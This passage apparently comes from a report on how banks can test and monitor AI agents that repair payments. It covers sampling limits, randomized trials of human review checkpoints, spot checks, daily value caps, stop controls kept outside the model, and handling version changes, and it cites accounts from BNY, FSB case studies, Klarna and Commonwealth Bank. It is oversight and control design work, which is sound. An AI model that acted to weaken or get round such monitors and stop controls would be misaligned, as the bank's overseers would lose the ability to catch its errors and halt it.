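Six hundred repairs without an error cannot show that a particular mistake happens less than once in a million repairs. To show that, the desk would need three million repairs without that mistake, which is every repair it makes in 300 working days, and the supplier would probably have changed the model by then.

The desk can test for these mistakes. For example, it can give the model instructions with amounts written as 18.400,00, as many European companies write them, and check whether it ever pays $18.40 or $1,840,000. Passing 50 such tests shows that the model can handle those cases, but it doesn't establish the error rate on real payments.

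Auditors also use monetary unit sampling, which gives each dollar, rather than each payment, the same chance of selection. A $50,000 payment is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 one. This method better estimates how much money is being misdirected, but it may miss a fault that affects only small payments. The desk could run both kinds of sample and keep human approval for its largest payments whatever the results.

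### Testing whether a checkpoint works

In The Business Times, Pan argues that banks need evidence of where human review catches material problems, where it changes what an agent was going to do, and where it adds delay without reducing risk.

A bank can get this evidence by randomly assigning half of a group of similar repairs to review and the other half to release. It can't get it by comparing the repairs its filter sends to review with those it releases, because the filter sends the riskier ones to review. Suppose the bank runs the randomized test on 8,000 repairs of small amounts, 2% of which are wrong, and reviewers detect 70% of the errors but wrongly change 1% of the correct repairs.

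| | Released | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong at the start | 80 | 80 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | – | 56 |
| Correct repairs that reviewers spoil | – | 39 |
| Wrong at the end | 80 | 63 |

The log would record 95 changes by reviewers, but review prevented only 17 errors. At $150 per error, that saves $2,550, while the reviews cost $8,000. A difference of 17 could also easily be due to chance, so the bank would need a larger trial. With 40,000 repairs, the bank would expect 400 errors without review and 315 with it, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

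At the end of the trial, someone who does not know which group each repair was in should investigate a random sample from each group and count the errors. Complaints and returned payments are easier to count. Many errors never lead to either, but the share that goes undetected is probably similar in both groups. The bank should also record how long each payment took, to measure the delay that review causes.

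A trial that assigns individual payments to review or release can understate the benefit of review. If a reviewer notices that the model misreads a customer's template and the bank fixes the error, results improve in the released group too. Assigning whole customers to one group or the other avoids most of this problem, but the bank then has fewer independent units and needs a longer trial.

Such a trial is acceptable only where a mistake does limited harm. The desk might run it on payments below $500 to accounts the customer has paid before, and end it early if total losses reach a set limit. Refusals of consumer loans would be a poor choice, because a mistaken refusal could make an applicant lose a home purchase, and the applicant may have a legal right to human review.

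Pan accepts that a bank may keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. The bank should then be able to say what risk the checkpoint controls, and shouldn't count it as a way of catching errors.

### Monitoring after release

The FSB's draft suggests that people periodically spot-check generative AI outputs, and that firms repeat the tests they ran before deployment. The desk could check 100 random released repairs a day for $200. At the usual error rate of 0.5% among released repairs, it would find about two errors in a five-day week. If the rate rose to 2%, it would find about seven. An alarm that goes off when the desk finds five or more errors in a week would have about an 83% chance of catching that rise in the first week, and would go off falsely in about 3% of normal weeks.

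Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning because the desk doesn't have to know which repairs are wrong. It can track the share of instructions with no bank code, the share in each language or the share that the filter flags. If the flagged share jumps from 20% to 30%, someone should check why, although the cause may be harmless, such as a large new customer.

Complaints and reversals can reveal errors that reviewers miss, but they take days to arrive, so yesterday's payments tend to look better than last month's. The firm should compare payments over the same length of time, for example by counting only complaints received within ten days of each payment.

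A limit on total daily value restricts the damage when all these signals fail, but only if the limit is narrow enough. If the desk normally releases $16 million a day, a $20 million cap would not stop a hundred wrong payments of $2,000. A $200,000 daily cap on automatic payments to accounts the customer has never paid before would limit the loss from one common kind of fault, however many payments it affected.

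The FSB draft describes stop controls that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual return from automatic to human operation. At the desk, staff might first hold one customer's payments, then all payments to new accounts, then all payments. The person watching the desk at night should be able to do this without finding a manager. The controls should work outside the model so that they don't depend on the system they have to stop, and the bank should practise using them.

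The draft suggests updating, redeveloping or retiring the system when results are poor. If the concerns are milder, a firm can test the system more and monitor it more closely, or restrict it to lower-risk work until the concerns ease. The desk could write these responses down beforehand, so that staff can lower the limit after a bad sample without debating what to do.

### When the model, prompt or tools change

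This evidence applies only to the version of the system that produced it. The FSB draft warns that small changes in the wording of a prompt can significantly change a language model's output. If a repair agent is given a new tool for emailing customers, the firm can't use the agent's record of accurate bank codes to predict whom it will email.

The desk can start by running the new version on past instructions whose correct repairs are known. Suppose that in 10,000 repairs, the new version fixes 90 of the old version's 200 errors but makes 60 new ones. The error rate falls from 2% to 1.7%. However, if the old version released 40 of its errors without review, and the new version fixes only 18 of those while 45 of its new errors have confidence scores high enough for release, unreviewed errors rise from 40 to 67. A more accurate model can therefore make selective review less safe until the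 bank resets its thresholds.

After the replay, the bank could use the new version for 5% of live payments, with a person approving each one, before returning to the previous level of automation. A change to a few words of the prompt may need only the replay. If the new version can take new kinds of action, such as sending emails, the bank has good reason to go back to having a person approve each of those actions.

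The bank should also keep the old version available if it can. According to the FSB draft, going back to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some AI systems. If the supplier has retired the old version, the desk's only fallback may be people or rule-based software.

### What firms have reported

Public accounts of firms expanding automation usually report hours saved or the number of agents or users. They rarely give error rates from before and after a firm removed an approval step, which is the evidence another bank would need.

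The growing number of AI "digital employees" at BNY doesn't show that people there review less. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that the bank had more than 100 in October 2025, with human managers, doing work that included payment remediation. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) put the number at 134 by February 2026, and PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) put it at about 140 by April. The bank has an interest in impressing investors with these figures.

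At least one of these agents still works under human-in-the-loop control. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* describes an agent at BNY that handles clients' questions about payments. It gathers records, drafts a reply and queues it for a human manager to approve. Clients who once waited days now get an answer the same day. Microsoft supplies technology to BNY, but if its account is right, most of the delay came from work before the approval, and the bank could remove that delay while keeping the reviewer.

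BNY has since tried giving agents more authority. In a pilot with Microsoft, agents on both sides negotiated the price of a US Treasury bill trade within preset limits, according to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*. BNY is seeking a patent on the method and plans to extend it to repurchase agreements, a form of short-term secured borrowing, and to negotiations with more than two parties. One successful trade is almost no statistical evidence of reliability, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The preset limits and the record of every message and human decision are better reasons for confidence.

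The FSB's case studies give more figures, but outsiders can't check them because the firms are unnamed. One regional bank uses generative AI to extract financial data and draft credit proposals for small and medium-sized businesses. A preliminary proposal now takes 15 minutes instead of more than a day. The tool extracts data with just over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of its content as valuable. That accuracy is good enough for a draft that someone checks, but far too low for release without review. The tool also matched manual review in spotting inconsistencies and signs of fraud in every test case. The FSB does not say how many cases there were, and 30 successes in 30 cases would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

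An international insurer in the same draft says it eliminated about 400,000 instances of manual processing in 2025. In one workflow, which handles about 4,000 requests a month, a preliminary assessment that used to take one to three days now takes about 45 seconds. Underwriters still review the draft assessment, so the 45 seconds presumably excludes their time.

Singapore's MindForge case studies cover DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. Yeo (2026) reports in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* that DBS introduced its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, in phases with human oversight. This is DBS's own account of its system, and phased deployment can add users at each step without reducing review.

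Firms have less reason to publicise a retreat from automation than an expansion of it. Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but began recruiting people again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

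In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice bot that, it said, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union, which was defending those jobs, said that calls were rising and that team leaders had to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, said its assessment had been wrong and let the staff keep their jobs.
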